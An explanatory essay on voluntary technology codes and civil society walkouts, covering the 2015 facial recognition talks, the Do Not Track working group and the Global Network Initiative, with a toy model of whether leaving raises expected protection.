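# What happens to voluntary technology codes when civil society groups walk out

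## What a voluntary code is and what leaving one can change

A voluntary code is a set of rules for company conduct that companies are not legally required to adopt. Governments tend to turn to one when a technology is new, the public is uneasy and legislation looks slow or unlikely. Companies sometimes write these codes alone, but often they negotiate them with civil society groups and others, usually by consensus, in what is called a multistakeholder process. Civil society groups are non-profits that advocate for consumers, rights or the public rather than for an industry or a government.

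A walkout is a public exit from a voluntary code, or from the talks to draft it, made in protest by one or more civil society groups. In June 2015, for example, nine privacy advocates quit US government talks on a facial recognition code because companies would not accept even a minimal right to walk down a street unidentified (The Intercept, 2015). Groups that walk out generally hope that binding law will achieve what the code did not, while their critics expect a weaker code and no law.

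### How a code gets written, and how it can bind

The talks that broke down in 2015 followed a process the Obama administration set out in 2012. The administration had drawn up a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, seven broad principles for handling personal data, and wanted interested parties to turn them into detailed codes for particular markets or technologies. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, convened the meetings, which were open to anyone. The participants set their own procedures and wrote the codes. Each company could then decide whether to sign up.

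Signing a voluntary code has legal consequences. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that publicly promises to follow a code and then breaks it has arguably deceived its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can take action against the company. The FTC still uses its consumer protection powers for new technology, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) illustrates.

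In 2012, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million after the FTC charged it with placing tracking cookies on the computers of people using Apple's Safari browser, having told them that Safari's default settings would block those cookies. The FTC also pointed out in its complaint that Google had advertised its membership of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry body whose code requires members to disclose how they collect and use data. But the penalty was for breaking an earlier settlement, from October 2011, in which Google had promised not to misrepresent its privacy practices. The charge about the industry code depended on the same settlement, according to the legal news site JD Supra, because Google had also promised there not to misstate its compliance with private privacy programmes. A company under no such order faces less risk the first time it breaks a promise.

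A company that never signs a code has even less to fear, because it has made no promise to break. The law professors Rubinstein and Hirsch (2012), in *Multistakeholder Process To Develop Consumer Data Privacy Codes of Conduct*, warned the NTIA before the talks began that joining a code would only add to such a firm's legal exposure. Firms that already follow an industry code of their own have a different reason to stay away, since consumer groups would try to tighten it. Rubinstein and Hirsch thought the rewards on offer, consumer trust and some leniency from the FTC, were too small to outweigh either worry.

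How much each side needs a deal depends on the fallback rule, meaning the law that applies if the talks produce nothing. Companies that will face a strict statute if talks fail will make real concessions to get an agreement, while companies that face no rule can wait. In Rubinstein and Hirsch's reading of the history of American privacy self-regulation, firms committed to codes far more readily when stricter regulation was a credible threat, and there was no such threat in 2012. Kaminski (2016), in *When the Default Is No Penalty*, later reached the same conclusion about the NTIA talks. Her title refers to the "penalty default", a fallback made deliberately unpleasant so that the party with the most information has a reason to bargain. With so little federal privacy law, companies had no such fallback to avoid, and Kaminski suggests that they may have regarded the code itself as the penalty.

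The threat of law pushes companies towards voluntary codes, but a code can also make binding law less likely or weaker, an effect called displacement. In some fields, governments openly agree to accept a code in place of law. Rubinstein and Hirsch describe environmental covenants, common in Europe and Japan, in which an industry negotiates targets with a government that is threatening to regulate, and the agreement replaces the threatened rules. In technology policy, such a bargain is usually unspoken, and it's harder to tell whether one was made. Researchers have looked for displacement in both experiments and case histories.

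### What civil society groups bring, and what they lack

Companies know their own products best, but consumer groups understand how those products harm people and are willing to object when a draft leaves those harms out. They are invited partly for this reason, but mainly because their involvement gives the code legitimacy. In *Multistakeholder Process To Develop Consumer Data Privacy Codes of Conduct*, a submission to the same consultation, Mulligan and Doty (2012) argued that a code written by private parties on a matter of public policy will not win wide support unless participation is broad and the result looks fair.

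The FTC would have to decide case by case whether following a given code was good enough, and Mulligan and Doty expected the breadth of support behind the code to influence that decision. If they were right, a consumer group's signature gives companies that follow the code more protection, and a group that withdraws its name removes some of that protection.

The groups usually lack a veto. The administration spoke of agreement among all participants, but it also told them to decide in advance how they would finish without it. Rubinstein and Hirsch advised against requiring unanimity. They drew on the Common Sense Initiative, a US environmental programme of 1994 to 1998 in which industry and community groups sought consensus on regulatory reforms. Four years of meetings yielded five complete projects, and one lesson was that a unanimity rule invites delay and obstruction. Rubinstein and Hirsch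 proposed instead letting dissenters record a minority view and moving on. That is a sensible way to get a document finished, but it also means the other participants can outlast a group with a fundamental objection. They also passed on a warning from the literature on negotiated regulation that parties do not compromise on fundamental values.

### Exit and voice

The standard terms for this situation come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which examines what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state lets them down. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice), and loyalty keeps some people complaining when they could easily leave. Hirschman thought that exit tends to weaken voice. When dissatisfied parents move their children to private schools, for example, the state schools lose the people most likely to have fought for improvement.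 In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, he also suggested that the managers of a "lazy monopoly" may want to give the critics who make them most uncomfortable a way to leave.

A walkout combines what Hirschman called exit and voice, because the groups leave and speak publicly as they do so. The political theorist Brian Barry objected in 1974 that Hirschman had treated two decisions as one, whether to leave and whether to speak, and that a person can do both at once. *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa's review of the work since Hirschman, recounts this objection.

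Schoppa summarises formal models in which speaking has an effect only because the speaker can leave. In the model of William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder (2017), a government gives way to a citizen only if the citizen would lose little by leaving and the government values keeping that citizen more than what it would give up by conceding. Their example is the Wallenberg family, which controlled about 40% of the Swedish stock market and got low taxes on capital without having to ask. By this reasoning, a consumer group's prospects of changing a voluntary code look poor. The group would lose little by leaving, but it would withdraw only its name, not capital. Its threat to leave has force if the companies or the convening agency need that name, and if the rule that would apply without a code is weak, the companies may not need the code at all.

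Schoppa thinks these models leave out half of politics. They assume people have already organised, whereas in his view people often organise because they have no way out. When leaving is impossible and conditions worsen, many of them conclude at the same moment that only collective pressure will help. I think his point applies fairly well to any technology that people cannot avoid. A group can walk out of a meeting on facial recognition, but the people it speaks for still cannot avoid the cameras. The walkout ends the group's voice in that meeting, and its value depends on whether voice grows elsewhere, most obviously in a legislature.

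### How a walkout could strengthen or weaken later law

An exit helps most directly by undermining the code's claim to represent everybody. In Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks*, Alvaro Bedoya, a Georgetown privacy lawyer who took part in the 2015 walkout, said that without consumer groups there was no "multi" left in "multistakeholder". A legislator who might have deferred to an agreed code then has less reason to, so the code is less likely to displace legislation. This works only if somebody in power was relying on the groups' assent. The NTIA regretted the departures and announced that meetings would continue for those who wanted them.

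Leaving also frees staff time. Mulligan and Doty wrote of a "numbers problem": the United States has many privacy organisations by international standards, but their number is limited, they are already spread over many venues, and few employ people with the technical training that drafting requires. Staff can then work on bills instead of attending drafting sessions, though this achieves little unless a legislature is ready to act.

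Legislators may also take an exit as a sign that self-regulation has failed. Groups often complain about industry, but a group that leaves also gives up its seat, so its exit ought to be more believable than a complaint. The groups that left in 2015 said they wanted their withdrawal to prompt a rethink of the whole multistakeholder process. But legislators can instead conclude that the groups were unwilling to compromise. In *Our View on Facial Recognition Privacy Talks Breaking Down*, Brackeen, the founder of the facial recognition company Kairos, agreed with the advocates that companies should need consent in most commercial settings. He still blamed the breakdown on "lines in the sand" and complained that the press was covering the walkout and ignoring the issues.

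Brackeen also named the main danger of walking out, that a text finished without the privacy groups would lack the checks they had been there to provide. A weaker text does further harm if it becomes the basis for law. Legislators short of time like to start from something that industry already accepts, so whoever shapes the voluntary code may also shape the statute. The accord that President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed in September 2026 suggests that it may in time make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

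Groups that leave also lose current information about the industry and contacts they could use when lobbying for a law. In drafting sessions, outsiders learn what companies say they can and can't do, and which firms would depart from the industry's shared position. Mulligan and Doty stressed that many participants take part in these processes repeatedly, and that codes are easier to update and enforce when those people end on good terms.

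### A worked example

A toy calculation helps to see which of these effects matter most. The numbers are illustrative and measure nothing real. Suppose that protection for the public runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Let *c* be the strength of the code, *L* the strength of a possible law, and *p* the chance that the law passes. If a law replaces the code when it passes, then

expected protection = (1 − *p*)*c* + *pL*.

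In this example, a law is worth 0.8 in protection. If the group stays, the code is worth 0.2 and the chance of a law is 0.10, so expected protection is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. If the group leaves, the code is worth 0.1 and the chance of a law is *p*, so expected protection is 0.1 + 0.7*p*. Leaving therefore gives more expected protection only when *p* is above 0.16 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.23.

| Situation | *c* | *p* | *L* | Expected protection |
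|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.26 |
| Leave, chance of law unchanged | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| Leave, break-even | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.8 | 0.26 |
| Leave, and the soft code drags the law down | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 0.19 |

To break even, the walkout has to more than double the chance of a law, which is a lot to expect from one public protest. If the softer code becomes the template, so that the eventual law is worth 0.5, the chance needed to break even rises to 0.40.

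If the group was gaining nothing by staying, the code is worth 0.1 whether the group stays or leaves, so any rise in *p* makes leaving the better choice. Displacement also favours leaving. Suppose the group's presence gave the code so much credibility that the chance of a law was 0.10 instead of 0.25. Leaving then yields 0.275, slightly better than staying. Most arguments about whether a particular group should have left depend on what it was gaining by staying and how far its exit could move *p*, both of which are hard to observe, even years later.

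The formula ignores time. A law that arrives after eight years leaves people with the weaker code, or with nothing, for eight years.

### Judging what happened

Four outcomes are open to inspection after a walkout, and they can point in different directions.

- **The code's text.** Did the draft get weaker or stronger after the groups left, above all on the point they left over?
- **Its survival and adoption.** Did the remaining parties finish it, and did companies sign? In the US, a strong text that nobody adopts gives the FTC no broken promise to pursue.
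- **Later law.** Did a legislature pass binding rules, and do they cover the disputed point?
- **Company conduct.** Did companies change what they do? They may do so because of a lawsuit or a nervous customer, with no help from the code or a new statute.

Later legislation is the most cited outcome of a walkout and the easiest to misread. When a law follows a walkout, that sequence doesn't show that the walkout caused the law, because nobody can observe what would have happened had the groups stayed. In the facial recognition case, Illinois and Texas already required informed consent before the talks collapsed, and The Intercept cited an estimate that these laws covered one American in eight. A later statute elsewhere could be due entirely to their example rather than to the events of June 2015.

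There are other reasons a law that follows a walkout may not have been caused by it. Public alarm about a technology can both break up the talks and prompt legislators to act. Groups may also leave because they see a bill coming and would rather work on that. And over a long enough period, some legislature will pass something about almost any controversial technology.

Better evidence that a walkout helped produce a law would be a sponsor who cites the walkout, former participants who draft the bill, or a statute containing the very clause that companies had refused. Comparison with similar talks that nobody left would also help. The absence of a law proves just as little. If an exit raised the chance of legislation from 0.10 to 0.30, it did a lot of good by the arithmetic above, but there would still be no law seven times out of ten.

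## Two exits in 2013: Do Not Track and the Global Network Initiative

In 2013 two voluntary codes on online privacy lost participants in protest. One was Do Not Track, a proposed browser setting that would ask websites not to track the user across the web. A prominent privacy advocate quit the Do Not Track talks in July, and the main coalition of advertisers quit in September. The other was the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which internet companies and human rights groups had set up in 2008. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, left it in October. Do Not Track is the more useful case because participants left from both sides and a regulator later explained in writing why the setting's failure called for a binding rule.

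### A signal with no agreed meaning

Do Not Track lets a browser add one line to each page request: "DNT: 1" if the user prefers not to be tracked, or "DNT: 0" if the user prefers to allow it. The browser adds nothing if the user has made no choice. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) defines tracking as collecting data on a person's activity across several distinct contexts and then keeping, using or sharing it outside the context it came from. By this definition, an advertising network that builds a profile of a reader from a newspaper, a shop and a medical site is tracking that reader, while a newspaper that records which of its own articles the reader opened is not.

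The Do Not Track signal passes on a request but does not block anything, and the specification leaves open what a website must do in response. Those requirements were meant to go in a companion document, which was the subject of most of the fighting.

Advocates proposed Do Not Track in October 2007, when a coalition led by the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the FTC for a national list modelled on the Do Not Call list for telephone marketing. Little happened until July 2010, when the FTC's chairman, Jon Leibowitz, departed from his prepared remarks at a Senate hearing to call for an industry-led version. *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014) traces this history and draws on interviews with people who took part in what followed. Browser makers began adding a Do Not Track setting, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which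 writes technical standards for the web, formed a working group that first met in September 2011. Advertisers, who already had their own scheme in which an icon on an advert led to opt-out tools, were unenthusiastic about the project.

The two sides disagreed about what the problem was. Many advocates thought collecting people's browsing histories was itself wrong, while companies thought they were entitled to collect the data and that any limits should apply to its use. They divided the same way even on technical questions. Yahoo's Shane Wiley argued that hashing an identifier, which replaces it with a scrambled code, was enough to separate the data from a real person. Edward Felten of Princeton and Jonathan Mayer of Stanford answered that the data was still personal if somebody could link it back to a person.

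In the summer of 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of advertising trade groups, proposed its own text. According to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013), the proposal would have limited how companies kept the specific web addresses a user had visited, but let them continue collecting and using general interests such as "interested in travel". In mid-July the working group's co-chairs rejected the proposal and kept a rival text, known as the June Draft, as the basis for further work.

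No law would take effect if the talks failed, so companies lost nothing by stalling, as Tene and Hughes point out. Alexander Hanff, an advocate they interviewed, thought the best result for industry was for the talks to produce nothing, since tracking would continue in the meantime. The closest thing to a fallback rule was browser makers' ability to change their software without anyone's consent. In August 2012 Microsoft decided to switch Do Not Track on by default in Internet Explorer, which had more than half of the desktop market. Advertisers had been negotiating over a setting they expected most people never to turn on, and they now faced losing a large share of their audience at once. Everyone interviewed, including the advocates, described the decision as a disaster for the talks.

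Mayer thought these shocks from outside the W3C did more than its meetings to bring the sides closer. He recalled that advocates suddenly made concessions when Microsoft's move threatened the negotiations, and that advertisers hinted at their own when browser makers looked ready to take technical measures against tracking.

### Mayer's resignation

Mayer was a graduate student in computer science and law who had joined the working group as an invited expert, which exempted him from the participation fee. His resignation took effect on 31 July 2013. In *Resignation from the Tracking Protection Working Group*, Mayer (2013) counted 10 in-person meetings, 78 conference calls and 7,148 emails by then. The group was 18 months behind schedule and still had not settled what information websites could collect, or whether they could ignore browsers that set the signal by default.

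He gave both substantive and procedural reasons for leaving. He wrote that the advertisers' proposal would do little for privacy, and that Yahoo and the advertising trade bodies, as well as consumer groups, had objected to the June Draft, with at least 23 contested issues still open. He added that the group had no credible timetable and no clear rules for amending texts or making decisions. He was particularly annoyed that the chairs had postponed the end-of-July deadline on their own authority, when the minutes had recorded for months that work could continue past it only if the group affirmatively decided to go on.

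Few people tried to change Mayer's mind. One participant, who had agreed to the introduction of the June Draft, replied that rejecting the advertisers' main amendments was the most important step towards resolution in two years, and that this was "not the time to leave". The other replies were mostly farewells. Chester (2013), who ran the Center for Digital Democracy, thanked him and looked forward to his future work. Wenning (2013), of the W3C staff, wished him success and promised that the group would keep working on the open issues. Swire (2013), the law professor who co-chaired the group, added that he had understood Mayer to have "long planned to pursue other matters after July".

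That remark makes the case harder to classify. Mayer's protest was public and detailed, but he may have been leaving anyway, and he took no organisation with him. Tene and Hughes wonder whether he had represented 2.5 billion internet users or just himself. The consumer advocates stayed. In March 2014 the group's invited experts still included Chester, and John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, whose organisations would both join the 2015 walkout from the facial recognition talks. When the advertisers left, the law-firm blog Inside Privacy (2013) called them the first member to act on the general feeling that the talks weren't working, although Mayer had left seven weeks earlier. His resignation is therefore poor evidence of what happens to a code when organised civil society abandons it, though it is good evidence of why a critic might give up.

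EFF nearly supplied that second kind of evidence. Two hours after Mayer's letter, its lawyer Tien (2013) told the group that EFF was very sceptical of any path to consensus. He also observed that the group had previously needed to agree to continue, but now that it had missed its deadline, the talks would continue unless people left, and each member had to decide alone whether to go. EFF was reluctant to leave because it wanted to be there to protect users as long as the process existed.

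Mayer moved to work that needed no agreement from advertisers. He had already written a cookie-blocking patch for Mozilla's Firefox browser. He told the trade publication AdExchanger that he now planned to concentrate on the Cookie Clearinghouse, a project of Mozilla and a Stanford centre to list which cookies browsers should allow or block (*Jonathan Mayer To ‘Do Not Track’ Working Group*).

### The advertisers leave

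The DAA withdrew on 17 September 2013. In a letter to the W3C, the DAA's managing director, Mastria (2013), complained that after two years the working group had not defined "tracking" or the harm it was trying to prevent. He accused Swire of rejecting the industry's proposals "out of hand" and promised that the DAA would run a new forum on how browser signals could be used to protect privacy.

Mastria also quoted two passages from Mayer's resignation letter, his verdict on the procedure ("This is not process: this is the absence of process") and his line about no longer being able to justify the time. He presented both as proof that all sides had given up, but left out Mayer's opinion of the DAA's proposal. Critics who leave can easily overlook that once they publicly declare that a process has failed, companies can cite them when leaving for opposite reasons.

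Swire replied the same day, in a message preserved in an email thread from Jaffe (2013) at the W3C. He wrote that the group had spent more time on the DAA's text than on any other proposed change, and that the co-chairs had issued about 40 single-spaced pages explaining their decisions. But Swire, who had stepped down in August, agreed with the DAA about the prospects for a standard. He no longer saw a way to reach one that both sides would actively support.

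The industry's exit was only partial. Within hours the Interactive Advertising Bureau and the Direct Marketing Association, both part of the DAA, told the group that they would stay. In *The DNT ship is listing*, Van Holst (2013), a Dutch digital rights advocate and invited expert, wrote that he believed the remaining advertisers were there to prevent a standard that would force them to respect privacy. He wanted the W3C to admit defeat and the European Commission to step in.

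The W3C instead continued the talks and appointed two new co-chairs, from Adobe and the Center for Democracy and Technology, according to IAPP's *W3C Not Ready To Give Up the Ghost*. The group later published the signal as a Candidate Recommendation, a draft that developers are invited to try out, according to The National Law Review's *Web Standards Group Releases Candidate Recommendation*. The rules on what websites should do reached the same stage in April 2016. Their final version, *Tracking Compliance and Scope*, edited by Doty, West and colleagues (2019), sets out practices that a website "may claim" to follow. The talks therefore produced both documents, and the code survived on paper after the industry's main coalition left.

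Hardly anyone used Do Not Track, and on 17 January 2019 the W3C closed the working group because "adoption has not proceeded", according to the notice from Jia (2019). Fielding and Singer add that there was no sign of planned support from browsers, advertising companies or anyone else whose cooperation the signal needed.

The DAA's departure explains little of this. Trade bodies had been warning before September that they would not adopt the June Draft, and the two that stayed were as free as the DAA to ignore the result. An earlier W3C privacy standard, P3P, had failed with no walkout on record. Finished in 2002, it let browsers compare a site's privacy policy with the user's preferences. According to Tene and Hughes, Internet Explorer was the only major browser to adopt it, and thousands of websites posted bogus policies to get past the browser's cookie blocking.

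### California gives a similar signal legal force

Do Not Track never became binding, but a closely related mechanism did. The two are linked by California's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires websites to disclose how they respond to Do Not Track signals but lets them ignore the signals.

In 2018 California passed a stronger law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which gave people the right to stop businesses from selling their personal information. The statute required a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link, which users would have to find and click on each site. The state's Attorney General, who had to write the detailed rules, also required businesses to accept a "user-enabled global privacy control", a browser or device setting that sends the opt-out to every site.

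The California Attorney General's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains why the office made this compulsory. Its staff had reviewed many privacy policies under the older disclosure law and found that most businesses said they did not comply with Do Not Track signals. The office concluded that businesses would very likely ignore a new signal too if compliance were optional. The rules were approved on 14 August 2020, according to Stradling's *The CCPA Regulations Are Now Final* (2020).

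The legal duty covers the sale of personal information, whereas the advocates of 2013 wanted limits on collecting it. The setting must also clearly communicate a wish to opt out of sale, which is not quite the same as a general preference against tracking. Kelley Drye's *CCPA Update* explains that businesses may treat an old Do Not Track signal as an opt-out but don't have to. The Global Privacy Control, which sends websites a "do not sell" request, is the signal that acquired legal force.

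Goldman (2020), in *A Review of the “Final” CCPA Regulations from the CA Attorney General*, called the rule "terribly designed" and objected that it "wasn't in the CCPA". The Attorney General answered that the legislature had told the office to write rules to "facilitate and govern" opt-out requests, and that requiring a link did not rule out other methods.

Enforcement followed in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations that it had failed to tell customers it was selling their data and had ignored opt-outs sent through global privacy controls. The same day, the California Attorney General sent notices to other businesses over their handling of these opt-outs. The Sephora settlement was the office's first under the act and came out of a sweep of more than 100 online retailers, according to Hunton's *First CCPA Enforcement Action Settlement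 Announced by California AG* (2022).

Websites had to honour the signal, but browser makers still did not have to offer it, as BCLP's *How the California Opt Me Out Act Will Impact the AdTech Ecosystem* (2025) explains. The California Opt Me Out Act, signed in October 2025, requires browsers to include an opt-out setting that "a reasonable person" can find and configure, as quoted in Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025). Desktop and mobile browsers must comply by 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California’s Opt Me Out Act* (2026).

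The failed code therefore helped to produce binding law, and the evidence is unusually direct because the regulator gave the failure as a reason. But the Attorney General's argument rests on what businesses disclosed about the signal. It does not rely on the resignations of Mayer and the DAA, and the Attorney General could have made the same argument if both had stayed to the end. The argument depended on companies declining to adopt the standard and on a disclosure law that made them say so publicly.

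A compromise might even have done harm. If the group had agreed in 2013 on something close to the DAA's text, many companies could have reported complying with Do Not Track, and the Attorney General would have lost his best argument for compulsory rules. This is speculation, but it is how displacement would have worked here. Still, the failure left Californians waiting almost seven years after the summer of 2013 for an enforceable signal, and the voluntary one did almost nothing for them in the meantime.

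### The Global Network Initiative

GNI grew out of two scandals in China. Yahoo had handed over data about the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison as a result, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. By 2006, trust between internet companies and human rights groups was "at an all-time low" (EFF, 2013). Two years of negotiation led to principles on freedom of expression and privacy, which matter most when a government demands censorship or user data. By 2013, GNI's members included Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook, as well as human rights groups, investors and academics.

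Companies that signed the principles also submitted to assessments, in which outsiders examined their policies on privacy and free expression and how they applied them. The method relied on candour in confidential discussions, where human rights experts explained the dangers that vulnerable users faced and companies were supposed to say how far their systems could protect them. All members could then endorse what GNI published.

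The 2013 leaks about the US National Security Agency undermined that method by showing that companies had received secret US government orders they could not discuss, even with fellow members. EFF resigned on 10 October. In its letter, it blamed the government more than the companies, and acknowledged that many in the industry disliked the secrecy and that GNI's members had asked for permission to say more. But EFF could no longer sign joint statements that depended on knowing how secure a company's products were, and it doubted that any audit, "no matter how independent", would uncover weaknesses a government had secretly introduced.

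The obstacle for EFF was US law, rather than the usual complaint that a code is too weak. No redrafting of the principles could have satisfied EFF, and it made its return to the process conditional on serious surveillance reform. EFF also left on good terms. In its letter, it credited initiatives like GNI with encouraging companies to publish transparency reports and take more care over human rights, "all without government regulation or mandates". In its press release, EFF said it would go on advising GNI and the companies from outside, and it supported the groups that remained.

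The next critic to leave, New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, was harder on GNI itself. It withdrew on 1 February 2016, just as GNI was agreeing terms for admitting a group of telecom companies. In *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, Labowitz and Posner (2016) called the expansion premature. They wrote that GNI lacked the staff, money and governance to do its existing job, and that its members did not agree on what that job was. They wanted a credible and transparent system for judging whether companies complied. They would have been glad to discuss these problems as members, but had concluded that the board and other members had too little interest in doing so.

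GNI went ahead with the expansion, and seven telecom companies became full members in March 2017. By then, GNI had kept operating for more than three years after EFF left. It also did the opposite of what the NYU centre had advised on the issue that led the centre to resign.

### Does it matter who leaves?

At first glance, the four exits fit a simple theory that a code collapses when the companies that must comply with it leave and survives when its critics leave.

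| Who left | What they contributed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Mayer, July 2013 | Expertise, but no organisation's backing | The Do Not Track talks continued |
| Digital Advertising Alliance, September 2013 | A route to compliance by advertisers | Drafting continued until 2019, with little adoption |
| EFF, October 2013 | Its name on joint statements and assessments | GNI continued and sought new company members |
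| NYU Stern centre, February 2016 | Academic standing and human rights expertise | GNI admitted the telecom companies |

Companies ended Do Not Track by not implementing it, which they could do without leaving the negotiations. By leaving, the DAA announced a refusal that was already well under way. The GNI departures don't show that a code can do without its critics, since two members left at different times for different reasons and the other human rights groups stayed. A real test would require most of them to leave together.

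The two codes were also at different stages. Do Not Track was still a draft that needed companies to adopt it, while GNI's members had already signed up and would have faced awkward questions if they left. That difference alone could explain why Do Not Track faded and GNI lasted, regardless of who walked out.

EFF's choices that year suggest that a critic deciding whether to leave should consider what its membership endorses, as well as whether the process is likely to succeed. In July EFF stayed in the W3C's Do Not Track talks, although it thought they would probably fail. Staying mostly took time, and EFF could still reject the text the group produced. In October it left GNI, although it thought GNI had done some good. Staying would have meant vouching for assessments it had no way to check, because the companies assessed were legally barred from telling it the truth.

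A critic's exit has another drawback for anyone hoping for legislation, because it leaves the companies in the code and so doesn't produce the kind of visible failure that California's regulator could point to.

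## The facial recognition talks and the 2015 walkout

In June 2015 nine privacy advocates left US government talks on facial recognition together. They were all the advocates who had taken part from the start, whereas in both 2013 cases most of the critics stayed. Trade associations led the work on the document that came out a year later. The agency that convened the talks published drafts from before and after the walkout, so readers can check how the text changed. It also ran similar talks on mobile apps and on drones, and some privacy groups stayed to the end of each.

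### Sixteen months of drafting

NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that ran the talks, announced them on 3 December 2013. According to NTIA's record, *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, the goal was a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct" that would apply the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights to commercial facial recognition. Participants met eleven times between February 2014 and June 2015. They began with briefings from technical experts and the FTC, then turned to definitions and competing clauses.

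Participants disagreed early about scope. At the second meeting, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Digital Democracy argued that commercial and government uses were so intertwined that the group needed to understand both, according to Next TV's *NTIA: Facial Recognition Guidelines Should Focus on Commercial Use*. NTIA kept the talks to commercial use.

To use facial recognition, a company first enrols people by using software to turn a photograph of each face into a template, a digital description of its distinctive features, which is stored in a database. The software later makes a template from a new image and looks for a close enough match. NTIA's *Proposed Stakeholder-Drafted Text* (2014), a compilation of participants' definitions and clauses, distinguishes authentication, which checks a claimed identity against one stored template, from identification, which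 searches the database for a name. Software can also simply detect a face or estimate the person's age and sex.

The ACLU's opening position, which appears in NTIA's *Proposed Principles that Might be Incorporated into a Code of Conduct* (2014), was that companies should need opt-in consent from enrolment onwards. A company would need informed, written and specific consent before enrolling anyone, and further consent before using a faceprint for a new purpose, selling it or sharing it. A camera could identify only people who had agreed to enrol. Under an opt-out rule, a company could enrol people from photographs it already held, and each person would have to find out and object.

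The trade associations and civil society groups disagreed about what needed restricting and whether identifying people without their permission is a harm in itself. ACT and NetChoice, which represent technology companies, proposed giving consumers "appropriate choices" without defining them. The Interactive Advertising Bureau wanted participants to look for solutions where they found "actual harm". NetChoice added that a code should not stop companies from doing with facial recognition what they were allowed to do by other methods. By that reasoning, software could greet a shopper by name because a shop assistant could. The ACLU answered that the technology could allow widespread tracking of the public and that a faceprint can often identify someone for more than a decade.

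The ACLU also proposed a clause in which signatories would acknowledge that nobody could fully protect the public from the technology's negative effects without legislation. This would have made displacement harder, since a company that had signed it could hardly cite the code as a reason not to legislate. The final text did not include the clause.

In June 2014 the International Biometrics Industry Association (IBIA) offered a draft of its own. In Next TV's *CDD, ACLU Troubled By Facial Recognition Guidelines*, Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy called it further evidence that industry lobbyists were running the process. Two large questions remained at the end of the year. One was whether to exempt systems meant to prevent fraud and theft. The other was whether the "default condition" everywhere else should let companies use facial recognition until someone objected, or only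 once someone had agreed. Eggerton reported in *NTIA Stakeholders Face Facial Recognition Decisions* that NTIA put both questions on the agenda for a meeting on 11 June 2015, six months after the previous one.

### The stranger on a public street

At that point the talks broke down. Alvaro Bedoya, the Georgetown privacy lawyer, told Next TV that the consumer groups had proposed a general opt-in rule with exceptions. When the industry participants could not agree to it, the groups offered a narrower rule, but the industry participants could not agree to that either.

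The groups then said they had asked, at a minimum, that people be able to walk down a public street without fearing that an unfamiliar company is tracking them and identifying them by name. This example avoids most of the complications around consent, because the person has no account with the company, has not entered its premises and has not uploaded a photograph.

Carl Szabo, NetChoice's policy counsel, publicly defended the industry's position by arguing against a much broader rule. In Politico's *Facial recognition talks in turmoil as privacy groups bail*, he said it would be onerous to make companies get consent in advance each time. Biometric Update's *Netchoice calls NTIA facial recognition meeting “extremely productive”* quotes his later warning against having to get "express written consent from friends and family" before tagging them in a photo album. These are fair objections to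 the ACLU's opening proposal, which would have required written consent almost everywhere, but they have little force against the street example. The trade associations may have refused to require consent even there because agreeing to one case would have conceded that identification can require permission, and the argument would then have been about which other cases qualified.

### The statement of 16 June and the replies

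The advocates announced their withdrawal on 16 June 2015, five days after the meeting, in a joint statement published by EFF (2015). Eight of the nine signatories came from the ACLU, EFF, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the Center for Digital Democracy, the Consumer Federation of America, Consumer Action, Consumer Watchdog and Common Sense Media. The ninth, Bedoya, gave his Georgetown affiliation for identification only.

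The groups that walked out wrote that they had taken part in good faith for 16 months and that people deserved more protection than they were "likely to get in this forum". They pointed out that a person can change a password but not the dimensions of a face. They said industry participants had been unable to agree on "any concrete scenario" in which a company should need permission. They considered this position out of line with consumer expectations, existing state law and even what companies were already doing.

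The nine groups did not offer to return in their statement. EFF had made its return to the Global Network Initiative conditional on surveillance reform, but the nine asked only for a reassessment of whether multistakeholder processes could produce effective privacy rules that companies would support and carry out. They were in effect asking the government to reconsider its method, which left the companies little to respond to.

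Some of the signatories had given up on the process well before the street example came up. In *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, Grant (2015) explained that the Consumer Federation of America considered it "inherently flawed" because companies had no incentive to agree to anything that might constrain their business. John Simpson, in Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Advocates Quit Commerce Department Facial Recognition Talks*, thought the process had been doomed from the start because Congress never passed the basic privacy law that was supposed to accompany the codes. He suspected that the Commerce Department mainly wanted something to show the Europeans.

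Bedoya gave a more tactical reason in Government Executive's *Groups Boycott Administration's Facial Recognition Talk*. He argued that a weak code would be worse than none because Texas and Illinois already had strong biometric privacy laws, and that advocates should push more states to follow. On this view, if the groups had stayed, they would have lent their names to a national standard weaker than those two states' laws.

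NTIA answered that privacy advocates had made "substantial, constructive contributions" and that a working group would now take on the hardest topics. Those included consumer consent and the use of facial recognition against fraud, according to Hunton (2015). Szabo told Government Executive that "consensus doesn't mean that everyone always gets everything they want." He said he hoped everyone could agree that a code would improve privacy, whoever wrote it.

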